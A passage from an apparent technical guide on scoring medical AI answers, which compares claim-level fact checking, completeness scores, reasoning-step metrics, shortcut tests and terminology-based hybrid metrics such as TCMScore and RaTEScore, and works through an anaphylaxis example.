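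3. **Verify** each claim against a source, such as a guideline. A person or a language model decides whether the source supports it.
4. **Aggregate** the verdicts. The most common result is factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims.

FActScore (2023) made this approach popular. It uses a language model both to split a text into claims and to verify them, and it was tested on biographies checked against Wikipedia. Biographies suit the method because a sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" makes sense on its own.

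Medical answers are harder to split. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, list what goes wrong when a program built for biographies splits an answer to a patient:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unverifiable | "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical source can confirm |
| Invented | "If the tests are rare…" becomes "the tests are rare" |
| Incomplete | "They may recommend that you see a specialist", without the condition that came before it |
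| Wrong form | "Take ibuprofen for your pain", a command that is neither true nor false |
| Dependent on context | "Ice is good for this situation", without saying which situation |
| Redundant | The same fact twice in slightly different words, so that it counts double |
| Omitted | A medical statement that never becomes a claim |

Dropping a condition is probably the most dangerous of these faults. Answer C's one error is saying to give adrenaline "only if antihistamines bring no improvement". If the splitter drops this condition, the three remaining claims, about the drug, the dose and the site, are all true, and Answer C gets a perfect score.

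### MedScore's results

MedScore changes the first two steps. GPT-4o mini receives each sentence together with the surrounding answer, instructions for avoiding each fault, and eight worked examples. Huang and colleagues compared it with FActScore and with VeriScore, a 2024 successor that extracts only claims it considers verifiable. They used 300 answers that doctors had given on Reddit and that a Llama model had then expanded with explanations and sympathetic remarks. Two annotators also checked every claim from three of the answers by hand:

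| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers that yielded no claims | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Claims from the three hand-checked answers | 75 | 39 | 10 |
| Valid claims among them | 14 (19%) | 28 (72%) | 9 (90%) |

MedScore found twice as many valid claims as FActScore and three times as many as VeriScore. These ratios are rough because the sample was very small, at three answers, and the annotators' kappa was 0.68. FActScore's faults still seem real, since 61 of its 75 claims were invalid.

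The team then verified the claims from all 300 answers in four ways. VeriScore's figures leave out the answers from which it extracted nothing.

| Source of the verdict | FActScore claims | MedScore claims | VeriScore claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |
| OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | 84% | 95% | 94% |
| The doctor's original answer | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| Passages retrieved from medical texts | 45% | 63% | 65% |

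The measured factual accuracy of essentially the same answers ranges from 32% to 95%, depending on which splitter breaks them into claims and what those claims are checked against. Two published figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same splitter, source and verifying model.

MedScore's 63% against medical texts may understate accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that the search often returned no relevant passage, and their method counts an unsupported claim as false. Three verdicts (supported, contradicted and not found) would have separated wrong claims from failed searches. The 93% against the doctor's original answer may overstate accuracy, because it measures how closely the Llama model stuck to what the doctor wrote, and the doctor could be wrong.

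MedScore also did better than VeriScore on PUMA, a collection of health answers by the public on Yahoo! Answers, finding no claims in 10% of the answers, against 54% for VeriScore. But splitting an answer into claims can hide a risk, as one of the team's examples shows. Someone had asked for the quickest way to lose weight, and the reply mentioned starving oneself and laxatives before advising against them. MedScore's three claims were that starving isn't considered healthy, that the answer mentions laxatives, and that quick weight loss isn't healthy. These could all pass a fact check, although a doctor would still be unhappy with the answer. A safety gate should therefore assess the whole answer as well as its claims.

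How claims are checked matters as much as how the answer is split into claims. *MedProbeBench* (2026), which tests models on writing medical guidelines, has a "factual consistency" score for claims that cite a web page. A claim passes if the page is accessible and a language model judges that the claim and the page are about the same or a closely related topic. This test catches invented and irrelevant citations, but it would miss the error in Answer B, because a claim that the dose is 5 mg and a guideline that gives 0.5 mg are about the same topic.

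### False claims and missing ones

Factual precision doesn't measure omissions, a limitation Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their method. The one-word answer "adrenaline", for example, scores 100% because its single claim is true. To find omissions, a grader has to check whether the model's answer includes each statement in the reference answer.

Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, did this with questions that patients had asked on K Health, an online clinic. Doctors wrote answers to 201 questions. Other doctors, with GPT-4 suggesting the splits, turned the answers into 1,589 statements. They marked 892 as "Must Have", meaning that an answer without them is medically inadequate, and 697 as "Nice to Have". Each model then gets two scores:

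Comprehensiveness = required statements that the answer entails / all required statements

Hallucination = number of statements, required or optional, that the answer contradicts

An answer loses nothing for leaving out an optional statement, but it does for contradicting one. The models are now history, but the results show why the two scores should stay apart. "Examples" means three sample answers in the prompt, and "retrieval" means that the model also received passages from medical websites:

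| System | Required statements covered | Contradictions per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples | 67.7% | 25.4 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples and retrieval | 62.9% | 15.4 |
| Bard | 62.5% | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 | 57.5% | 23.9 |
| MedAlpaca, a small medical model | 31.4% | 56.7 |

GPT-4 with examples covered the most, but it contradicted the doctors 51 times, against 31 for GPT-3.5 with examples and retrieval. Part of that difference arises because the GPT-3.5 system declined to answer 4% of the questions, and those questions couldn't produce contradictions. On the questions it did answer, it had 16.1 contradictions per 100, still the lowest rate.

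A single contradiction can matter a great deal. One model answered that there were no known major interactions between the anxiety drug Buspar and the antidepressant Zoloft, but the doctors warned in their answer that the combination may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous reaction.

K-QA's hallucination score counts only contradictions of the reference answer, so it misses an invented side effect that the doctors never mentioned. Factual precision can catch that error because it checks the model's own claims. To find both invented and missing statements, a benchmark has to check each claim in the model's answer and also check whether that answer includes the statements in the reference answer.

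The extra annotation took fairly little time. Doctors spent about 400 hours writing the 201 answers, while splitting the answers into statements took about 30 hours and sorting the statements by importance took about 20. Leaving the sorting to a model is riskier. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o selected the required statements for one of the datasets, and a medical student independently labelled 293 of them. The two sets of labels matched on 80.9%, but kappa was only 0.55.

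K-QA also used a model, GPT-4, for verification. On 402 statements, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three physicians 83.0% of the time, and pairs of physicians agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as consistent as a physician, but roughly one in six of its verdicts is open to dispute.

### The three anaphylaxis answers, claim by claim

The anaphylaxis question already has a list of required facts. If the experts make the outer side of the thigh optional, since Answer A mentions only the thigh muscle, five required facts remain.

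| Required fact | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is adrenaline | True | True | True |
| It comes first, without waiting for another drug | True | True | **False** |
| It goes into the thigh muscle | True | True | True |
| The dose is 0.5 mg | True | **False** | True |
| Repeat after 5 minutes if there is no improvement | True | True | Missing |
| True claims / claims made | 5/5 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
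| Required facts covered | 5/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Safety gate | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Answer A now comes first, although it ranked last on every general metric applied to it. The verifier must be able to match epinephrine with adrenaline and 500 micrograms with 0.5 mg. Answers B and C have similar precision (0.80 and 0.75), but C's coverage is lower because it also leaves out the second injection. Only the gate clearly separates the two dangerous answers from the safe one. An answer that omitted the second injection but was otherwise correct would cover 4/5 of the facts, the same as the answer with the overdose.

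### VB-Score: four components and a total

A builder can also compute several automatic scores and publish both the parts and a weighted total. Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, do this with VB-Score, which has four components:

- **Entity F1** (30%) compares the medical terms in the two texts.
- **Semantic similarity** (30%) is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
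- **Factual consistency** (25%) comes from an entailment model that looks for contradictions.
- **Structured overlap** (15%) compares the items in lists, dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in either text.

The team tested three models, all now old, on 48 health topics from the US Centers for Disease Control, the World Health Organization, Britain's National Health Service and the Mayo Clinic.

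| | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity F1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Factual consistency | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Structured overlap | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| VB-Score | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The paper gives three different values for Gemini's entity F1 (5.8%, 5.0% and 2.6%). The table uses 5.0% because only that value reproduces the published total.

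Publishing the component scores lets readers see where the ranking comes from. Gemini leads GPT-4 by 0.07, and factual consistency contributes 0.25 × (0.70 − 0.34) = 0.09, which is more than the whole lead. Without that component, Gemini would come last. Sakib and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same under five sets of weights, but all five gave factual consistency a weight of at least 20%.

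The ranking therefore depends on one entailment model, which may not be reliable here. The paper calls this model RoBERTa in one place and DeBERTa in another. It also acknowledges that such models often label accurate answers "neutral" instead of "entailed". By its count, 79% of Claude's answers contradicted official health advice. That is hard to believe for basic questions about well-known diseases, and no clinician checked the answers. More likely, the entailment model gave low scores to many answers that were merely worded differently or covered other points.

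The entity scores are doubtful too. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the models fail to produce specific medical terms. But their extraction program found only 78 of 127 terms that people had marked by hand, and their matching rules deliberately don't treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same. The models' answers were also limited to 300 tokens, while the references averaged 287 words and ran to as many as 782. Entity F1 stayed below 10% even in an experiment where the models had the reference text in their prompt. The team attributes this to the models' architecture, but it seems more likely that even a good short answer would score poorly. Scoring a doctor's summary of each reference in the same way would test this.

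A weighted total like VB-Score also needs a rule that fails any answer scoring too low on a component such as factual consistency. Without one, an answer with zero factual consistency can still get 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.75, more than twice the best model's average. Sakib and colleagues set a failure threshold for each component, such as 0.50 for factual consistency, but use it only to count failures, so an answer below the threshold keeps its total. Scoring components separately is sound, and the counts of failures by component are more useful than the total, but the numbers themselves are too weakly supported to guide a choice between models.

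### Multiple-choice scores as a substitute

It would be convenient if multiple-choice accuracy could stand in for these scores, since it costs almost nothing. The CareQA study suggests that it can't. Besides the very weak correlations between multiple-choice and open-ended results, Arias-Duart and colleagues found that the metrics for open-ended answers formed three clusters:

1. Scores based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a given text.
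2. Word-overlap and embedding scores, such as ROUGE and BERTScore.
3. Scores from model judges.

None of the clusters correlated strongly with multiple-choice accuracy. A benchmark that reports both ROUGE and BERTScore may therefore seem to have two kinds of evidence when it has only one.

Models' scores on ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog were also not consistently correlated, even though both are open-ended benchmarks for turning a conversation between doctor and patient into notes. A builder therefore can't assume that a model with a high exam score will also write accurate answers. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, likewise call a single multiple-choice accuracy score a poor proxy for competence.

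### Expert steps as a reference for reasoning

To score reasoning, a builder can ask experts to write down the steps that lead to the answer. Zhou and colleagues did this for MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from ten existing medical datasets. Two physicians annotated each question independently, and a third settled disagreements. The score is step recall:

Step recall = expert steps found in the model's explanation / all expert steps

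In one example, a man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever and a cough, and a chest X-ray shows a new shadow. The question asks which microbe is the most likely cause. The experts' steps were:

1. The fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection.
2. New symptoms a week after admission suggest pneumonia caught in hospital.
3. In such patients who aren't on a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause.

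Llama 3.3 70B got the first two steps right and then chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so its accuracy on the question is 0 and its step recall is 2/3. The recall score reflects real medical knowledge, but it weights all steps equally, and the model missed the step that decided the answer. Marking some steps as essential, as K-QA does with statements, would help.

GPT-4o mini judged whether each expert step appeared in an explanation. Zhou and colleagues compared its scores with those of ten medical professionals, separately for each of the twelve models:

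| Method | Pearson correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Judge with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore | −0.17 to 0.45 |

Without the expert steps, the judge also scored explanations far too high, with averages between 0.82 and 0.91 where the experts gave 0.45 to 0.76. However, much of the high correlation may come from the shared list, because in one of the paper's two descriptions of the experts' task, they checked the same annotated steps as the judge. If that description is right, the result shows that a model can match explanations to a list about as well as people can, but not that the list captures good reasoning.

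Scores also depend on the judge. When the team tried other judges on Llama 3.3 70B's explanations, the capable ones gave scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models gave scores of 0.70 to 0.89. Judging took about five hours with a 70-billion-parameter model and about 62 hours with experts.

On accuracy, o3 scored 69% and MedGemma-27B, the experts' favourite for reasoning, scored 38%. Zhou and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that a wrong answer can rest on partly correct reasoning and a right answer on flawed reasoning. Step recall also favours models that explain at length, and because OpenAI does not show users o3's full reasoning, o3 may have worked through steps that its written explanation left out. The team also extracted the final answers with fixed text patterns, which can miss an answer in an unexpected format. The results suggest that MedGemma's explanations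 covered more of the experts' steps, but they do not establish that it reasons better than o3.

### Whether each step is valid

Step recall ignores anything the experts didn't list, so a model can add false steps without losing marks. Step validity starts from the model's own steps instead:

Step validity = correct steps / all steps in the model's explanation

In *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), the best model tested, Claude 4.6 Opus, answered 57.2% of the questions correctly. Two medical experts examined 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44 of the steps, so 78% were valid. About three-quarters of the errors came from misreading an image. The experts agreed well with each other (kappa 0.82) and about as well with a model judge (0.70 to 0.84).

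A validity of 78% can still leave most cases with at least one invalid step. With about four steps per case, only 0.78⁴, or about 37%, of cases would have no invalid steps if errors were independent. The share would be higher if the errors were concentrated in a few cases. Builders should report the share of cases with no invalid step, because one can be enough to mislead a doctor.

The definition of a correct step also varies. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), the judge assesses each step independently and marks it wrong if it contains a clear medical or logical error. One of the judges in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) follows a stricter rule and also marks a step wrong if the case doesn't support it. If a model writes that a patient with anaphylaxis "probably ate peanuts" and the case doesn't mention food, the step might pass under the first rule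 because it contains no clear medical error, but it fails under the second. The stricter rule seems better for clinical work, where an invented detail about a patient can be as harmful as a wrong fact about a drug.

Padding can inflate either version. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) therefore sorts steps into four types: citations of the patient's record, repetitions of earlier steps, redundant additions, and reasoning that advances towards the answer. Suppose an explanation has ten steps, of which eight restate the record correctly and two are reasoning, one of them wrong. Its validity is 90% over all steps, but the figure that matters is its validity over the reasoning steps, which is 50%.

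Answer C shows why step recall and step validity are both useful. It omits the step "adrenaline must not wait", which recall would detect, and includes a false step, "try antihistamines first", which validity would detect.

### Right answers by shortcuts

Models can also reach right answers without the information that a sound argument would need. Gu, Fu and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), using medical questions that come with images. The figures below are from the 2025 preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2026. The six main models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. The newest, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so none is close to the current state of the art.

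The most informative tests used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right on average.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 46.3% |
| Without the image | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 33.7% | 3.4% |
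| Without the image, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 31.4% | 33.7% | 0.6% |
| Without the image, all wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% |

Four models did much better than chance without the image. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it usually refused to answer, as a careful doctor would. Refusals lower accuracy, so a benchmark with a test like this should count a refusal as correct when essential information is missing.

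Reordering the options gives weaker evidence than replacing the wrong ones. After reordering, GPT-5 got ten fewer of 175 questions right without the image but eight more right with it, which suggests that much of the change is chance. In the replacement test, the correct option stayed the same and the new wrong options came from other questions. A model that could work out the diagnosis from the text should have done at least as well as before, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the original wrong options must have helped to give the answer away. The models may have remembered the questions, which are online, or learned how exam writers choose wrong options.

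In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with images that fitted one of the wrong options, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini's from 80.8% to 47.5%. These drops of more than 30 points suggest that the models had partly relied on familiar pairings of questions and answers, although the team acknowledges that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

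The team also read the models' explanations and found correct answers with invented support, including descriptions of features in images that the model had never received. The study gives examples of this problem but doesn't report how often it happened.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested four later models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max, under several kinds of stress. All four did equally well at recognising the most urgent problem. But when the test introduced contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases, while the other three remained correct. Averaging the results of both tests would have partly hidden that difference.

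### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A serious objection to all reasoning scores is that a model's written explanation may not describe the computation that produced its answer. A model that describes an image it never saw can't have used that image. In the study by Gu and colleagues, some of the explanations came from asking GPT-5 to justify an answer it had already given. A high score for such an explanation wouldn't be evidence that the model will reason well on the next case.

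The scores are still useful, although the objection is right about what they can prove. A doctor or patient may act on an explanation, so a false step can do harm whether or not it influenced the model's answer. If Answer C gave the right instruction but included the false step that antihistamines are the usual first treatment, a reader might apply that rule to the next patient. Step recall and step validity measure the quality of the explanation, as claim checking does for the answer.

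To find out whether a model depends on the facts it cites, the builder has to change those facts and see whether the answer changes. In the anaphylaxis question, the builder could make the patient a small child, who needs a lower dose. If the explanation mentions the patient's age but the dose stays at 0.5 mg, the age probably didn't affect the answer. Removing essential information or swapping images works the same way. These tests show which inputs affect the answer, but not whether the written steps match the model's internal ones. Without such tests, "quality of explanation" is a more accurate name for the score than "reasoning ability".

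## Combining terminology matching with learned similarity

Checking every claim in every answer requires a capable verifier, and usually some experts to check the verifier. Many benchmark builders would prefer a formula that a program can compute in seconds. They often build a hybrid metric by starting with a count of professional terms, then adding a trained model to cover what the count misses.

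### Matching terms and concepts

The simplest way to count terms is with a fixed list. For the anaphylaxis question, suppose the list contains intramuscular, adrenaline, epinephrine, thigh and antihistamine. The reference answer uses all of them except antihistamine. Answer A uses only epinephrine and thigh, so its precision is 2/2, its recall is 2/4 and its F1 is 0.67. Answer B uses the same four terms as the reference and has an F1 of 1.0. Answer C uses all five, which gives it a precision of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.89. Answer B still scores highest despite its overdose, because its only error is a number and the list contains no numbers.

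A plain text search for listed terms will find "adrenaline" inside "noradrenaline", which is a different drug, so the program should look for the longest listed term at each point in the text. It also has to treat "antihistamines" as a form of "antihistamine".

Synonyms are a bigger problem, which mapping terms to concepts partly solves. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a vocabulary maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, groups names for the same thing under one concept. MEDCON, a 2023 metric, uses the program QuickUMLS to look up the phrases in both texts, then compares the two sets of concepts. Adrenaline and epinephrine count as one concept, so the reference answer has three concepts: the drug, the intramuscular route and the thigh.

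| | Term F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A (correct, reworded) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Answer B (tenfold overdose) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer C (delays the injection) | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Answer A gains 0.13 but remains last. The table assumes that the program doesn't recognise "into the thigh muscle" as a synonym for "intramuscular", which is likely if it only looks up strings. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise MEDCON for this inflexibility in *RaTEScore*, which introduces a metric for radiology reports.

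A third way to find terms is to train an entity recogniser, a model that marks the professional terms in a text and usually labels their type. It can find phrases that no list contains, such as a doctor's own description of a symptom, but its mistakes carry over into the metric.

PsychBench, the benchmark of psychiatric inpatient cases, shows how much the choice of matching method matters. Wang and colleagues trained a recogniser on 47,194 sentences of Chinese medical text and then on psychiatric records that weren't part of the benchmark. They compute two scores from the terms it finds:

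- Entity F1 counts only exact matches between the terms in the model's answer and those in the reference answer.
- Entity BERTScore takes each term in the reference answer, finds the most similar term in the model's answer by cosine similarity, and averages the results.

On the task of distinguishing between similar disorders, Deepseek's answers had an entity F1 of 28.3% and an entity BERTScore of 89.8%. Neither figure measures how much of the content was right, because exact matching gives no credit for a symptom described in other words, and cosine similarities between medical terms tend to be high even when the terms mean different things. Entity BERTScore also varied little from case to case (a standard deviation of 2.4 points, against 12.6 for entity F1), which makes it hard to distinguish good answers from bad ones. It averages only over the terms in the reference answer, so listing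 every symptom in the textbook would not lower the score.

The recogniser had an F1 of only 0.66. Suppose it finds each term with a probability of 0.66, independently in each text, and never marks anything else. Two texts that use the same terms would then have an expected entity F1 of about 0.66. Part of the gap between a model's score and a perfect score may therefore come from the recogniser.

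Wang and colleagues checked that the two scores respond to mistakes. In the task of summarising a patient's history, both scores were significantly higher for correct answers than for answers with errors about symptoms or the course of the illness. Many metrics have less evidence behind them, but a significant difference between group averages doesn't mean that the scores can identify individual wrong answers.

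### How TCMScore works

TCMBench, the benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, has its own hybrid metric, TCMScore. Yue and colleagues designed it because the same idea can appear in very different words, such as "catching a cold from the chilly wind" and "external attack of wind cold". TCMScore compares a model's explanation with the official one, so it covers only 1,300 of the exam questions.

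The metric needs a term list and an entailment model. With advice from experts, Yue and colleagues compiled 61,987 terms from official publications on diagnosis, treatment and disease codes, and from an existing knowledge base. They also trained an entailment model on exam questions. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Split the model's explanation and the official explanation into sentences.
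2. For every pair of sentences, one from each text, compute a term score from the listed terms they share.
3. For the same pair, have the entailment model estimate how well each sentence follows from the other, and average the two directions.
4. For each official sentence, turn the term scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiply each entailment score by its weight.
5. Average the results and multiply by a length penalty.

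The term score therefore affects the total only by setting how much each sentence of the answer counts. The idea is that a sentence full of the right terms is probably the one that addresses the point, so its meaning should matter most.

### Problems in the printed formulas

The term score combines precision (*P*), recall (*R*) and diversity (*D*). Diversity appears to be the share of distinct terms among all the terms used, so that repeating a term lowers it. The paper gives this formula:

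term score = 3 × *P* × *R* × *D* / (*P* + *R* + *D*)

Yue and colleagues call it a term F1, but the printed formula isn't a harmonic mean, which for three numbers is 3*PRD* / (*PR* + *PD* + *RD*). If all three are 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.5, while the printed formula gives 0.25. Both formulas give 1 when all three are 1, so a sentence that scores 0.5 on all three would get a quarter of the weight of a perfect one, instead of half.

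The normalisation in step 4 matters more. Suppose the official explanation has one sentence and the model's has two:

| | Term score | Weight | Entailment score | Weight × entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.00 | | 0.750 |

If the term scores were 0.06 and 0.02 instead, the weights would still be 0.75 and 0.25, and the total would still be 0.75. The metric therefore does not penalize an answer whose terms match poorly throughout. If an answer has only one sentence, that sentence's weight is always 1, as long as it shares at least one listed term with the official sentence. The terminology half of the metric then has no effect on the score, as would happen with all three anaphylaxis answers, since each is a single sentence.

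The weighting can also give too little credit to the paraphrases that the metric was meant to handle. A sentence that explains "external attack of wind cold" in everyday words may contain no listed term, so it gets little or no weight even if the entailment model scores it correctly.

The average in step 5 has a different problem. The printed algorithm adds up the weighted scores and divides by the number of sentence pairs. But the weights for each official sentence already add up to 1. Dividing by the number of pairs also divides by the number of sentences in the answer, so the score can't exceed 1 divided by that number. In the example above, the total of 0.75 becomes 0.375. A perfect two-sentence answer would get at most 0.5, and a perfect five-sentence answer at most 0.2.

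The published results don't fit this formula well. GPT-4 averaged 45.7%, which would be possible only if many of its explanations had just one or two sentences, but Yue and colleagues describe them as detailed. Their program probably calculated the average differently, for example by dividing by the number of official sentences. The code would show which calculation they used, but the description of their released code lists scripts for generating answers and computing accuracy and none for TCMScore. Anyone who wants to use the metric should ask for the original code or treat the printed formula as a starting point.

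The length penalty is e^(1 − log(longer)/log(shorter)), where "longer" and "shorter" are the lengths of the two texts. The paper doesn't make clear whether to measure length in characters or in sentences. If the official explanation has 100 characters, an answer of 200 characters keeps 86% of its score and one of 50 characters keeps 84%. If length is measured in sentences, a two-sentence answer would keep only 37% against a four-sentence official explanation, and a one-sentence text would make the program divide by zero. With either unit, a correct answer loses marks for being longer than the official one. Yue and colleagues criticise ROUGE for being sensitive to length, but a score with this penalty is still sensitive to it.

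### What the entailment model learned

An entailment model could in principle catch an error such as a wrong dose, since "the dose is 5 mg" contradicts "the dose is 0.5 mg". Whether it does depends on its training examples.

Yue and colleagues built their training set from 9,788 exam questions with official explanations. For each question, they combined the question and its correct answer into one statement, paired the statement with the question's explanation, and labelled the pair as entailment. They then ranked the explanations of other questions by how similar their wording was to the statement. They randomly chose up to three of those ranked 20th to 100th, paired each with the statement, and labelled these pairs as contradictions. This gave 29,497 pairs. They swapped the order of the two texts in half of the pairs because explanations tend to differ in length from the statements.

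An explanation of a different question is usually about something else rather than a contradiction of the statement. For the anaphylaxis question, this method might pair "the first drug for anaphylaxis is adrenaline" with an explanation of how to treat asthma. It would never pair the statement with a version of its own explanation that has one fact changed, such as the dose. A model can therefore do very well on these pairs by recognising whether two texts have the same topic, which is close to what an embedding already measures.

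| Entailment model | Held-out pairs | Questions from TCM-ED |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 41.5% | 4.1% |
| After the extra training | 96.5% | 95.4% |

The improvement is large, but the original model was trained on English sentences. About 69% of the training pairs are contradictions, so a program that always chose "contradiction" would beat the original model if the held-out pairs have a similar mix. The paper describes the TCM-ED test as containing only matching pairs, so a program that always chose "entailment" would score 100% on it. The results show that the trained model can match explanations to questions, but they don't show that it can detect a single wrong fact in an otherwise correct explanation, which is the kind of error that a metric for an expert field most needs to catch.

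### Results for six models

The scores below are out of date, since the models are from 2022 and 2023, but they are still useful for examining the metric. Accuracy covers all 5,473 questions, while the other columns cover only the 1,300 with explanations. BARTScore, a general metric, measures the probability a trained language model assigns to one text given the other, and values closer to zero are better.

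| Model | Accuracy | ROUGE-1 | BARTScore | TCMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.9% | 4.8% | −3.91 | 45.7% |
| ChatGLM | 44.8% | 4.9% | −4.17 | 43.5% |
| ChatGPT | about 45% | 4.9% | −3.92 | 43.4% |
| Chinese LLaMA | 10.9% | 2.0% | −4.40 | 10.5% |
| HuaTuo | 18.4% | 2.5% | −5.45 | 8.8% |
| ZhongJing-TCM | 27.0% | 3.4% | −6.06 | 7.8% |

The bottom three are small models with 7 billion parameters, and TCMScore ranks them in the reverse order of their accuracy. ZhongJing-TCM answered the most questions correctly of the three but got the lowest TCMScore. Chinese LLaMA got the highest TCMScore of the three, although its accuracy was below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

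Yue and colleagues conclude that training on traditional Chinese medicine taught ZhongJing-TCM the facts but damaged its ability to reason and explain. That may be right, but they also report that ZhongJing-TCM, like HuaTuo, wrote little and had trouble producing specific explanations. A very short text gets a low TCMScore regardless of why it is short, so the result doesn't show whether ZhongJing-TCM's explanations were bad or mostly missing. Reporting the share of empty or near-empty explanations separately could settle this.

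TCMScore also ranks the six models almost the same way as BARTScore. Only ChatGPT and ChatGLM change places, and TCMScore separates those two by only 0.1 points. TCMScore does show a much wider gap between the large models and Chinese LLaMA, but experts would need to judge whether that gap reflects quality better than BARTScore's narrow one.

The human evaluation was too small to answer this question. An expert in traditional Chinese medicine and a medical doctoral student rated the models' answers to 18 questions for accuracy, professionalism, clinical reasoning, objectivity and comprehensiveness, without knowing which model had written each answer. GPT-4 came first on all five criteria. ZhongJing-TCM did well on accuracy but worse on the rest, again because it gave few specific explanations. These ratings broadly fit the TCMScore results, but Yue and colleagues do not report a correlation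 between the two. They also suggest that factual errors lowered ChatGPT's and Chinese LLaMA's TCMScores, but did not test this by introducing such errors and measuring the effect.

### Comparing entities by meaning and type

Radiology researchers have taken a different approach, in which the learned similarity applies to individual terms instead of whole sentences. RaTEScore, by Zhao and colleagues, compares a generated report on a scan with a radiologist's report:

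1. A trained recogniser marks the medical terms in both reports and gives each a type: anatomy, abnormality, disease, non-abnormality or non-disease. In "no evidence of pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), for example, "pleural effusion" is a non-abnormality.
2. An embedding model trained on medical definitions turns each term into numbers, so that "lung" and "pulmonary" come out close together.
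3. For each term in one report, the program finds the most similar term in the other. If the two have different types, it multiplies their cosine similarity by a penalty.
4. The program averages these similarities, with a weight for each combination of types. An abnormality counts for more than a normal finding, because readers of a radiology report assume that anything it doesn't mention is normal.
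5. It repeats the process in the other direction, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

Suppose the reference report rules out a pleural effusion, the generated report finds one, and neither contains anything else. Plain term F1 would be 1.0 because both reports contain the same term. With an illustrative mismatch penalty of 0.4, RaTEScore would be 0.4. Zhao and colleagues used a program to search for the penalty and weights that best fitted radiologists' ratings.

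To test this treatment of negation, they had a language model rewrite 847 reports twice, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning. A good metric should give the synonymous version the higher score:

| Metric | Synonymous version scored higher |
|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 67.0% |
| CheXbert | 66.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 46.3% |
| METEOR | 16.8% |
| BERTScore | 14.0% |
| BLEU | 11.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 11.7% |

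The general metrics, which handle both synonyms and negation badly, nearly always failed to score the right version higher. RaTEScore did far better but still failed in a third of the cases. Some of those failures may be due to the rewrites, since a language model wrote them. CheXbert, an older tool that recognises only 14 chest conditions, did almost as well as RaTEScore.

RaTEScore's recogniser may account for some of the remaining errors. Its F1 was 0.57 on the team's test data, so it often marked the wrong words or assigned the wrong type. If it labels a ruled-out finding as an abnormality, a correct report receives the mismatch penalty. Replacing the embedding model with any of four alternatives also lowered the correlation with radiologists' ratings, from 0.54 to between 0.37 and 0.52.

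*HARE* (Kim, Ong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, and added relations between terms. Histopathologists annotated 1,465 reports to train two models. One recognises terms such as diagnoses, body sites and the results of staining tests. The other links each staining marker to its description, and each diagnosis to any qualifying phrase. Both models discard predictions made with less than 70% confidence. The HARE score adds an embedding-based F1 for terms to an F1 for relations, so it runs from 0 to 2.

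Comparing relations can detect an error that term matching misses. Suppose the reference report describes staining as strong for marker X and patchy for marker Y, and a generated report swaps the two. Both reports contain the same four terms, so the F1 for terms is 1. The links between the terms are all wrong, so the F1 for relations is 0. Because HARE adds the two parts, the wrong report still scores 1 out of 2.

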